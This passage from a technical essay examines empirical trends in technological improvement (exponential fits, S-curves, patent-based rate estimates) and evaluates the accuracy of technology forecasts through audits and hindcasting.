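| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 3% | 22 years | 11, 1881–1993 |

The published rates are slopes on a logarithmic plot (the constant k), not annual percentage increases. The difference is tiny for domains that improve slowly, but in optical telecommunication a slope of 0.651 means that performance nearly doubled each year. Some of the rates are also based on less data than the last column shows, because the researchers used only record-breaking points and, where a series was long enough, only those after 1976.

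In the slowest domains, a good fit is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Hybrid corn, one of the two later additions, is an example. Its yields per acre, which Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) collected for *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, rose by 1.2% a year between 1996 and 2015, or about 26% in total. An exponential and a straight line with the same endpoints differ by less than 1% over such a small rise, which is far less than the variation in harvests.

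Magee and colleagues (2016) call the exponential "not perfect" even where r² exceeds 0.9, and say it is best treated as a foundation for more complex, nearly exponential descriptions.

### Sahal's relation

The 28 domains also gave the group a way to compare time with effort as the horizontal axis. The comparison depends on a piece of algebra that the economist Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose that performance y and some measure of effort E both grow exponentially:

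y = y0·exp(kt) and E = E0·exp(gt).

The second equation gives t = ln(E/E0)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

y = y0·(E/E0)^(k/g).

If performance grows exponentially at rate k and effort grows exponentially at rate g, performance is a power law in effort, with exponent w = k/g. Wright's law is the case where effort is measured by cumulative production. A good power-law fit does not show that production causes improvement, because any two quantities that grow exponentially are related this way, even if they grow for unrelated reasons.

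To test the relation, Magee and colleagues fitted three lines for each domain: log performance against time, log effort against time, and log performance against log effort. They then checked whether the third slope equaled the first divided by the second. Sahal had measured effort by cumulative production. Magee and colleagues measured it by patents in all 28 domains, and also by production and revenue for integrated circuits.

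The relation w = k/g, where w is the exponent, held quite accurately wherever all three fits had an r² above 0.7. This is almost a mathematical necessity, so it is better evidence of careful measurement than of any economic law. The relation does show how arbitrary the exponent is, since its value depends on how effort is measured. If performance grows at k = 0.36, units sold at g = 0.50 and revenue at g = 0.12, the exponent is 0.72 with units as the measure of effort and 3 with revenue. In both cases w·g is 0.36, the rate of improvement with time.

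In some domains the number of patents did not grow exponentially, but performance still did. Fewer than half of the 28 domains passed the quality screens for a power law in patents, and nine had an r² below 0.5. In *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics* (2014), Benson takes such results as evidence that time is the more fundamental variable.

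This conclusion is only partly justified. The results show that a domain can keep improving exponentially without an exponential increase in its own patents. But patents are an imperfect measure of effort, while time is measured without error, which biases the comparison in favor of time. A domain may also benefit from work done elsewhere, which is not included in its own patent count.

Better evidence would come from a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, when governments ordered what they needed for the war. Growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs, so neither law fully explains it.

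### Evidence for shrinking doubling times

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalyzed Koh and Magee's six information series and rejected the exponential in all of them. The original straight-line fits relied on ordinary regression, which assumes that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line and that each point's deviation from the line is independent of the others. They found that the deviations violated both assumptions.

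They replaced the exponential with a more flexible curve,

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where λ controls the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(α + βt). A positive λ gives growth that is slower than exponential, and a negative λ gives superexponential growth. The doubling time at any date is

(ln 2/β)·(1 + λ(α + βt)),

which changes by λ·ln 2 each year. With λ = −0.1, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.07 years each year, or seven years in a century.

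They also let errors persist, with a covariance between two deviations that decays exponentially with the time between them. Persistent errors matter because a long run of points above or below a line can look like curvature. Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series.

A negative λ makes the curve hyperbolic, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. Nagy and colleagues found the estimated dates too uncertain to be meaningful, so they also tried two curves that have no such date. One joins two exponentials at a date estimated from the data, and the other is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. On the Bayesian information criterion, the two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbolic one in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic one in four, but all of the differences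 were too small to show which curve fits best. A likelihood-ratio test favored the two-piece curve over the simple exponential in all six series, though the standard version of that test exaggerates the evidence when the break date is also estimated from the data.

The same kind of data can support both a constant rate and a rising one, partly because R² hardly distinguishes between them. If a technology's doubling time fell steadily from 2.5 years to 1.5 years over three decades, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of noise-free data would have an R² of 0.996. Most of the 28 domains have noisy records that are shorter or sparser than this, so they could have accelerated considerably and still passed Magee and colleagues' screens.

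The fit also depends on the unit of analysis. Nagy and colleagues studied whole functions, such as calculation by any means, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Suppose one technology doubles in performance every 10 years, and a rival that starts a thousand times worse doubles every two. The rival takes the lead after about 25 years, so the best available performance doubles every 10 years before the crossing and every two years after it. If every technology improves at a constant exponential rate, growth in the best available performance can only speed up, because a technology must be growing faster than the leader to overtake it. Both findings can therefore be correct, one for domains and the other for functions. The good scores of the two-piece curve are consistent with this, as is the economist William Nordhaus's finding of a major break in the trend of computing speeds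 around the Second World War, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones.

Improvement may also accelerate within a domain, and batteries are a possible example. Koh and Magee estimated that energy per kilogram rose 2.8% a year from 1884 to 2005. Benson's estimate for the same measure was about 3.4%, and Triulzi and Magee's was 7.0%, from a series that begins in 1970. Progress may have sped up, but the estimates may also differ because the studies chose different data points.

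There are also reasons to doubt the superexponential reading. In Nagy and colleagues' model, the errors fade with time. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, in which the effect of a lucky decade is permanent, so a series can appear to curve even though its underlying rate is constant. The data also stop in 2004. Since 2013, the record for supercomputer speed has grown more slowly than before. That is only one series, but a fitted curve with ever-shorter doubling times would have predicted faster growth.

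Only a test on later data can decide between the two readings, since Nagy and colleagues themselves call fits to past data unreliable. The choice matters little for short forecasts. If the technology whose doubling time has fallen to 1.5 years keeps accelerating as before, it will be ahead of a constant exponential by 15% after five years and by a factor of 20 after 20 years.

### Why some technologies improve faster

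Information technology improved faster than energy technology throughout the period Koh and Magee studied, including the nineteenth century. They therefore rejected the popular explanation that energy technology improves more slowly because it is older and closer to its limits. They also rejected the popular idea that exponential progress is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which engineers work to meet a target because everyone expects them to. This may have happened with Moore's law, which the chip industry used for planning, but it cannot easily explain trends that nobody had plotted until Koh and Magee did.

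Koh and Magee's explanation is modularity, the degree to which engineers can change one part of a system without redesigning the rest. Systems that carry a lot of power produce waste heat and other side effects, and their parts must match one another closely to avoid losing energy. Systems that process information need little power, so their designers can more often treat the parts separately. Koh and Magee admit they have not ruled out other causes, such as differences in demand.

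Basnet and Magee turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, inventors combine design ideas from a shared pool to produce new ones. In each time step, every idea has on average one chance to pair with another, and each pairing succeeds with probability P. A pool of N ideas therefore allows N/2 attempts per step, which add P·N/2 new ideas, so the pool grows exponentially at the rate K = ln(1 + P/2). With P = 0.25, K is 0.118, and a simulation gave 0.116.

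This exponential depends on inventors reusing the same basic ideas without limit. When Basnet and Magee allowed each basic idea to appear only once in any combination, growth began exponentially but then slowed and stopped, as in an S-curve. In their account, science keeps progress going by supplying new basic ideas, and better instruments in turn help science. The model therefore gives a reason for long exponentials only if new discoveries keep arriving.

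Each domain draws on the same pool at its own rate. Two properties of the domain determine that rate:

k = K·A/d.

Here d measures how many other components a typical component affects. When d is high, an idea that improves one component is more likely to worsen another, so fewer ideas succeed. The scaling exponent A is the percentage gain in performance from a 1% change in a design parameter. Transistor density, for example, rises with the inverse square of line width, so a 1% reduction in width gives about 2% more transistors per unit area, and A is 2. If the pool grows at 12% a year, a domain with A = 2 and d = 1 improves at 24% a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 4 improves at 3%.

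The model can produce most of the observed range from a single pool of ideas. But with two adjustable quantities per domain, A and d, it could also produce almost any other range. It explains the differences only to the extent that researchers can measure A and d independently of the rate of improvement.

### Estimating rates from patents

Few technologies have long performance records, so Magee's group looked for a way to estimate rates of improvement without them. Benson and Magee compared the improvement rates of the 28 domains with ten characteristics of their patents. The best predictor was the average number of citations a patent receives from later patents within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement. A model that combines this average with the patents' average publication year explains 64% of the variation in rates. They estimate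 that, because of errors in measuring the rates, even a perfect theory could explain only 80–84% of the variation.

The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.33 that was not statistically significant. Citations to scientific papers did no better, with a correlation of 0.20. Benson and Magee compare the growth of knowledge to a rising sea that is equally available to every domain. They suggest that domains differ in how well they can use this knowledge, which is also the main idea of Basnet and Magee's model. They do not claim that citations cause progress. A domain with important new inventions would probably have both frequent citations and a high rate of improvement.

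Later work replaced citation counts with centrality, a measure of how well a patent connects others in the citation network. Triulzi and Magee list the resulting estimates beside the measured rates, and 21 of the 30 are within a factor of two. One of the worst errors is for electronic computation, which improved at 33% a year but has an estimate of 102%. The final regression was fitted to all 30 domains, so this comparison probably overstates how accurate it would be for new ones. However, the researchers had chosen centrality by repeatedly fitting half of the domains and predicting the other half.

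Singh and colleagues applied the method to 1,757 domains that together contain 97% of US patents. The estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% a year for the management of client-server networks. If the higher figure is a slope, like the measured rates, performance in that domain doubles every 3.6 months.

The highest estimates are the least reliable. Most of the fastest domains are in software, and researchers have rarely if ever compiled long performance records for software, so there is little data to check these estimates against. The fastest measured domain improved at 65% a year, and estimates much above that extrapolate beyond the regression's data. Because the method assumes that every domain improves at a steady exponential rate, the 1,757 estimates are not additional evidence that technologies improve exponentially. That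 evidence comes from about 30 measured domains, which account for less than 15% of US patents.

### The problem of surviving records

Those 30 domains are not a random sample. The compilers looked for long series from credible sources, and people tend to keep measuring a technology while it is still improving. If a technology stalls early, engineers lose interest and trade journals stop reporting its performance, so there is no long series to find. Benson and Magee recognize a version of this problem, which they call Darwinian. Of the many technologies under development at any time, probably only those that improve faster than the state of the art attract patents, users and researchers' attention.

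The researchers tried to check for selection bias by randomly splitting the 28 domains into two groups of 14, ten times. The correlation between early citations and rates of improvement varied little from group to group. This suggests that no single domain has much influence on the result, but the test cannot reveal a bias that all 28 share. For example, if the sample contains no technologies that failed early, neither group will contain any.

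Fitting only record-breaking points adds to the problem because it leaves out periods without improvement. Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year for 20 years and then not at all for the next 20. It sets no records in the second period, so the series contains only the first 20 years, which fit an exponential perfectly. The aircraft series, for example, has no points after 1975, so its R² of 0.98 measures the fit only up to that year and not whether the trend continued.

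The choice of metric can hide a stall in a similar way. Koh and Magee saw clear signs of saturation in only one series, engine power per dollar. Triulzi and Magee released a series for combustion engines that instead uses power per kilogram, which kept rising. There are good technical reasons to measure engines by weight, but an analyst who chooses metrics with hindsight will tend to prefer those that improved.

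The size of the bias is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to list the technologies under development at some past date, choose a metric for each from documents of the time, and follow all of them, including those that were abandoned. Until then, the finding that all 28 domains fit an exponential applies most directly to technologies that have already improved for decades. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a new technology with a few years of rapid growth will keep improving for that long.

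## S-curves, steps and stalls in single technologies

A single growth rate fitted to a whole record hides a technology's pauses and jumps. Researchers who follow one technology closely, or compare several year by year, find much less regular progress. This matters for extrapolation because a flat stretch can mean either that the technology has reached its limit or that the next improvement is late, and the data often look the same in both cases.

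### Components and whole products in disk drives

In 1992 Clayton Christensen published two papers testing Foster's S-curve on the disk drive industry, one of them on components. A disk drive stores data as tiny magnetized regions on a spinning disk, and a head just above the surface reads and writes them. Early drives had heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Engineers fitted more data on each disk by making these heads smaller and more precise, which became harder as they shrank. IBM switched early to thin-film heads and first sold a drive with one in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite heads and reached densities well above those at which IBM had abandoned them.

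IBM's engineers had therefore perceived a limit that other firms could push back. Christensen concluded that where an S-curve flattens may be specific to a firm. A firm that expects a technology to stall can also help cause the stall by moving its engineers to the replacement. A forecaster with only IBM's data on ferrite heads could have fitted a ceiling that IBM's competitors later exceeded.

Whole disk drives improved more steadily than their components. Storage density depends on the head, the disk's magnetic coating, the motor and the electronics, and engineers could often improve one of these while another was stuck. Replacing one component with another also appears as continued growth in the record of whole drives. A component's performance can therefore follow an S-curve when the product's does not, and a plateau in one component is poor evidence that the product is about to plateau.

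Christensen's other paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), covered new architectures, or new ways of putting the components together. The main examples were drives with smaller disks. New firms had an advantage over established ones in architectures, but not in components. Part of the reason is that a new architecture often looks worse on the established measure. The first 5.25-inch drives, in 1980, held 5 or 10 megabytes, when makers of minicomputers wanted 40 to 60. The drives sold instead to makers of desktop computers, who cared more about size and price. An analyst who plotted only capacity would have had no reason to expect these drives to take over.

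### Steps and waits

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, two marketing researchers, tested the S-curve on 14 technologies in 2005 and found that most did not follow one. Performance typically stayed flat for years and then made a large jump. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Gas-discharge lamps then improved substantially and regained the lead. A logistic curve fitted to gas-discharge lamps while they stagnated would have had a ceiling close to their performance at the time.

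They then worked with two statisticians on a model to forecast this kind of progress. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps or bytes per square inch for memory. This gave 804 yearly values.

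Their model, Step and Wait, treats performance as constant until it jumps. It has one formula for the size of the next jump and another for the time until it comes. Both combine the technology's own history with that of the other technologies. If the explanatory variables are left out, the expected size of the next step, on a logarithmic scale, reduces to

(a·m + M·n·s)/(a + M·n).

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken so far, s is their average size, and m is the expected step for a technology with no history. The constants a and M, estimated from all the technologies together, set the weight of each part. For a brand-new technology, n is zero, so the forecast is m. As steps accumulate, the forecast moves toward the technology's own average. The formula for the wait has the same form.

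The estimates differ widely between technologies. Incandescent lamps had an average predicted step of about 12% and a wait of almost 20 years, while magnetic storage had a step of about 42% and a wait of 15 months. The full model also adjusts for factors such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of competing technologies. More recent technologies tended to take larger steps after shorter waits, while those with more competitors tended to take smaller steps after longer waits.

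Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of each series and forecast them with each model. They also forced the smooth curves to pass through the last known point, which generally made their forecasts more accurate. The table shows the median error across the 25 technologies, converted from logarithms into a ratio. An error of 1.57 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.57.

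| Forecasting method | Error without explanatory variables | Error with explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the form of Moore's and Kryder's laws) | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass (an S-curve from research on product adoption) | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| Gompertz | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Step and Wait | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| No change from the last known value | 1.27 | |

Step and Wait had the smallest error, but more surprisingly, a forecast of no change (last row) was more accurate than every smooth curve, with or without explanatory variables. Much of Step and Wait's success also seems to have come from predicting no change. On five technologies its average error was zero to two decimal places, which is hard to explain unless performance stayed flat for all five years and the model predicted no step. For the first two test years, its median error across all the technologies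 was zero.

The model was much worse at predicting when a technology would take off. Its forecasts for LED lighting and laser printers were off by a factor of about four on average. Even the best of the eight models in that comparison was off by a factor of three on LEDs.

Steps also come partly from how the researchers built the record, because any frontier series moves in steps, even if engineering progress is regular. Five years is also a short test. If a technology improves by 10% a year, a forecast of no change is too low by a factor of 1.6 after five years and 6.7 after 20. The results are good evidence against using a smooth curve to predict performance in a particular year, but much weaker evidence against using one to estimate average growth over several decades.

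### Transistor density as a chain of pulses

Transistor counts are the best-known exponential record, but even they may consist of separate bursts. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied chips made by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, but chip area also doubled every 8.3 years. To isolate miniaturization, Burg and Ausubel divided the number of transistors by the area and used the densest chip of each year. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

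This pair of exponentials did not fit well. The errors persisted from year to year, and every value after 1999 lay above the line. Burg and Ausubel therefore fitted a sum of logistic curves,

T(t) = Σ K_i/(1 + exp(−r_i(t − τ_i))),

where T is density and each pulse i has its own ceiling K_i, steepness r_i and midpoint τ_i. A pulse takes ln 81/r_i years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In the version with two pulses, both took 9.5 years, and their midpoints were in 1979 and 2008. In the version with six, the midpoints were in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, and each pulse typically raised density about tenfold. Growth was negligible for at least three years between pulses.

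On a version of Akaike's criterion corrected for small samples, the pair of exponentials scored −26, the two pulses −40 and the six pulses −46, where lower is better. This is fairly good evidence that growth was uneven, but weaker evidence that there were exactly six pulses. The six-pulse model fits 18 parameters to at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel also started the fit from the results of an algorithm that searched the data for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and the criterion does not penalize that search.

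Their historical explanation makes the pulses more plausible. They associate the early ones with the planar transistor, the MOSFET (the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips) and the silicon gate, and the last with deep-ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns. However, they chose these inventions after finding the pulses, and the history of chips includes so many inventions that they were very likely to find some near the right dates.

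A chain of S-curves can look almost exactly like one exponential. If all the pulses are equally steep, and each arrives eight years after the last with a ceiling ten times higher, then each repeats the one before it at ten times the height. Total performance therefore grows exactly tenfold every eight years. On a logarithmic plot, this gives a straight line with a small ripple that repeats every eight years. With r = 0.8, the average steepness of Burg and Ausubel's six pulses, performance stays within about 18% of a curve growing steadily at 33% a year, a ripple that is almost invisible on a plot covering a millionfold improvement.

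The next table shows what happens if the chain ends. The ceiling of the latest pulse is 1, and the values include the contributions of earlier pulses.

| Years after the midpoint of the latest pulse | Performance if further pulses arrive | Performance if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 62.8 | 1.11 |

At the midpoint of the latest pulse, performance is only 3% lower if no more pulses follow than if they do. Eight years later, it is lower by a factor of almost six. The straight line on the earlier plot and its excellent fit would be real, but continued growth would depend on an invention that had not yet affected the data.

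Burg and Ausubel nevertheless wrote in 2021 that the next growth impulse "is due", because the midpoints of the earlier ones were 6 to 11 years apart. But a sum of logistic curves doesn't generate another pulse, so the analyst has to add one and choose its date and height. Burg and Ausubel also drew a further logistic curve through the midpoints of their six pulses, which suggested that density would level off after one or possibly two more. They call this a speculative leap, which seems right, since the ceiling is estimated from six points that are themselves estimates.

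By the time they published, other manufacturers had already passed the fitted ceiling, so the plateau in one company's record was not a limit for the industry, as with ferrite heads. Intel stopped reporting transistor counts and chip areas in 2014, so the official data end with the pulse centered on 2008, which levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimeter. Apple's M1 processor, which the Taiwanese company TSMC began making in 2020, has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimeters, or more than 130 million per square millimeter. Laptop chips of this kind use denser circuits than Intel's desktop processors did, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Extending the 33-month doubling from 2013 to 2020 would have given about 50 million, which is also too low but much closer.

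### The end of rising clock speeds

Some plateaus do last. One example is processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second. Intel's fastest processors went from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. Twenty years later, the company's fastest chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year.

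The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s. Capacitance and voltage both fall by s, and the clock can run s times faster. Power per transistor changes by

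(1/s)·(1/s²)·s = 1/s².

Since s² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit of area stays the same. For three decades, engineers could therefore make chips denser and faster without making them much harder to cool, provided they kept lowering the voltage.

By the early 2000s manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage as fast. The current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows exponentially as the voltage needed to switch it on falls. With V fixed, power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/s)·s = 1, and power per unit of area rises by a factor of s². A typical generation had s = 1.4, which doubles the heat from each square millimeter. Even with no increase in clock speed, the heat would rise by 40%. Desktop processors already gave off around 100 watts, close to what an ordinary fan and heat sink could remove. Intel canceled its planned 4-gigahertz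 Pentium 4 in October 2004, and manufacturers began to use their extra transistors for more processor cores.

The chip industry had expected clock speeds to keep rising. The 2001 edition of its joint forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, projected speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and almost 29 gigahertz in 2016. Engineers from the companies that made the chips produced the forecast. In 2010 Intel's desktop chips still ran below 4 gigahertz, and IBM's fastest mainframe processor ran at 5.2.

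The clock-speed series contained very little warning of the slowdown. The clock speed of Intel's fastest chip doubled from 1.5 to 3.06 gigahertz between November 2000 and November 2002, faster than the long-run trend, so a logistic fit in 2002 would have been useless. Over the next two years it rose only 24%. The slowdown was visible by late 2004, but it was shorter than the pauses Burg and Ausubel report in transistor density, after which growth resumed.

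Power density data provided a much better warning. In a speech in February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel pointed out that if power density kept rising at the same rate, chips would be as hot as a rocket nozzle by around 2010. Nobody could sell such a chip, so either the trend in clock speed or the trend in power density had to break. This reasoning identified a limit that no curve fitted to clock speeds could have revealed, although it did not give an exact date.

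Transistor density kept rising after clock speed levelled off, so a forecaster who had treated the two as interchangeable measures of "Moore's law" would have badly overestimated later clock speeds.

### Kryder's forecast for disk storage

Growth in disk storage density slowed less abruptly. Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Its popular form holds that density grows a thousandfold every 10.5 years, or doubles about every 13 months. Sood and colleagues measured a doubling time of 28 months for magnetic storage over their whole record. Over ten years, density would grow about 600-fold at the first rate and about 20-fold at the second.

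In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim compared hard disks with the technologies that might replace them by 2020. They assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year, doubling every 25 months. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold well over 10 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. In 2020 such drives held 2 terabytes, roughly three times as much as the best ones at the end of 2009. Capacity had therefore grown by about 11% a year, while growth of 40% a year would have multiplied it by 40.

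Here too, the obstacle was physical. Each bit occupies a patch of tiny magnetic grains. To make the patch smaller without adding noise, engineers must make the grains smaller, but very small grains lose their magnetization at room temperature. Grains of a more strongly magnetic material keep it, but the head cannot produce a field strong enough to write on them. The industry planned to solve this by briefly heating each spot with a laser while writing. Engineers had been working on this for years by 2009, but Seagate did not announce its first large-scale commercial line until January 2024.

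In the chain of S-curves, one curve was ending and the next came more than a decade late. Kryder and Kim knew about both the limit and the planned solution, and were mainly wrong about the timing. They also stated that their growth rate was an assumption made to compare technologies, so their projection was more conditional than many later retellings suggest.

In this case there was a warning in the series, because the assumed growth of 40% a year was already much slower than the rates quoted a few years earlier. Sood and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate of 60%, and the 13-month doubling of Kryder's law implies about 90%. A forecaster could have taken the drop as a sign that growth would keep slowing. But growth in density had sped up and slowed down before, so it might equally have steadied or picked up again. A sensible forecast would have given a wide range, with 40% near the top.

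### Audits of published forecasts

Writers remember the clock-speed and disk forecasts because they failed, so these cases cannot show how often technology forecasts fail. Measuring the failure rate requires collecting many forecasts and scoring them all by the same rule. The best-known audit of this kind grew out of work by the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, for the US Department of Defense. Its analysts first checked 310 forecasts. In a larger 2012 study, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

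*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, its horizon and the technology it concerned, affected its accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

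Their scoring rule counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was therefore correct if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% or 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more did, even though their margins were wider. The forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

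Long-range forecasts look much better in an audit by two US Army researchers. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

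Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from differences in scoring. Fye and colleagues asked whether an event happened near the predicted date. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype or an experimental system, so a technology that arrived ten years early would count as a success. They also gave partial credit and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". They discarded statements too vague to assess, which may have left them with the more careful forecasters. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention.

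The audit's results provide little evidence about growth rates, because most of the statements concerned whether a device would exist. The statement "A mortar round will be precision guided" can be true whether precision improves by 5% or 50% a year. Forecasting how good a technology will be in a given year is closer to the task that Fye and colleagues scored.

The audits agree that some fields are easier to forecast than others. In Kott and Perconti's sample, statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots, although their data did not explain why. An older set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts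 Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication.

Richard Albright, who carried out that review, suggested that forecasters in computing had a trend to follow, because by 1967 performance was already visibly rising and its cost falling at a steady rate. This is plausible and fits the better record of quantitative methods. But the panel judged forecasts for 2000, when clock speeds were still climbing. If the forecasters had used the same trend to predict processor speed in 2010, they would have been much less accurate.

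## Forecast errors measured by hindcasting

In a hindcast, researchers use a fixed rule to make forecasts from only the data available at some past date, then score them against what happened next. Repeating this for every possible date in dozens of records gives thousands of forecasts, enough to measure how quickly errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead. An audit of published forecasts, by contrast, depends on what forecasters chose to predict and how the auditors score those predictions.

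### How a hindcast works

Suppose a record gives a technology's cost in each of 20 years. An analyst first pretends to be in year 6, estimates the trend from years 1 to 6, and forecasts the cost for each of the next 14 years. The analyst then moves to year 7, estimates the trend from years 2 to 7, forecasts the next 13 years, and continues like this up to year 19. This produces 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 forecasts. The error of each is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as heavily as a forecast of half the true cost.

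These 105 forecasts overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than 105 independent tests. For example, a permanent price jump in year 10 spoils every forecast made before then for any later year. Researchers therefore pool many technologies.

Hindcasting still involves some hindsight. The trend is fitted only to earlier data, but the analyst chooses which technologies to include, already knowing how each one turned out.

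### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws. Its 62 records covered products from beer and aluminum to computers and aircraft, according to MIT News. Each record gave annual production and inflation-adjusted unit cost or price for 10 to 39 years.

| Law | What cost depends on |
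|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

At each past date, they fitted every law by ordinary regression to the logarithms of all the earlier data. They then needed a fair way to compare errors at different horizons, a horizon being the number of years between making a forecast and its target date. After trying many options, they modeled the square root of the absolute logarithmic error as a straight line,

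√|error| = a + b·τ,

where τ is the horizon. The intercept a and slope b each combine an average for the law with an adjustment for the technology. Estimating the adjustments separately would have taken 124 parameters, two for each technology. They instead treated the adjustments as random draws from a single distribution, which takes three. The model also allows for correlation between overlapping forecasts.

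Under every law, the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grows faster the further ahead one forecasts. For the cost of residential solar electricity, the expected error was a factor of two at 11 years ahead and a factor of about five at 21 years.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. Moore's errors grew slightly faster with the horizon, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law at long ones. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When time and cumulative production both rise steadily, a regression can hardly separate their effects and may give either one a very wrong coefficient.

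Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. A forecaster therefore needs to know how erratic a particular technology is, and Farmer and Lafond's later model was designed to take this into account.

### A random walk with drift

The regressions in the 2013 study start each forecast from the fitted line and not from the latest cost. Solar electricity had recently become more expensive than its trend, so the forecast began with a sharp drop in the very first year. That makes sense if deviations from the trend are temporary. Farmer and Lafond assumed that they are permanent. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with drift,

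y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Nothing pulls the cost back to an earlier line. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher, apart from any change in the estimated drift.

To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, so this average is the total change over the m years divided by m and depends only on the first and last costs.

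Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and because each has variance K² and they add up, they contribute K²·τ. The estimated drift is also wrong by an amount with variance K²/m. This mistake is repeated every year, so the resulting error is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large, or K²·τ²/m. The total error variance is

K²·(τ + τ²/m).

If the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.10 a year, with K = 0.15, an analyst with 20 past yearly changes would make a central forecast for ten years ahead of exp(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The range of one standard deviation either side runs from exp(−1.58) to exp(−0.42), or from 21% to 66% of today's cost. A 95% range would run from about 12% to 115%, so even after 20 years of decline the analyst could not rule out a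 higher cost in ten years.

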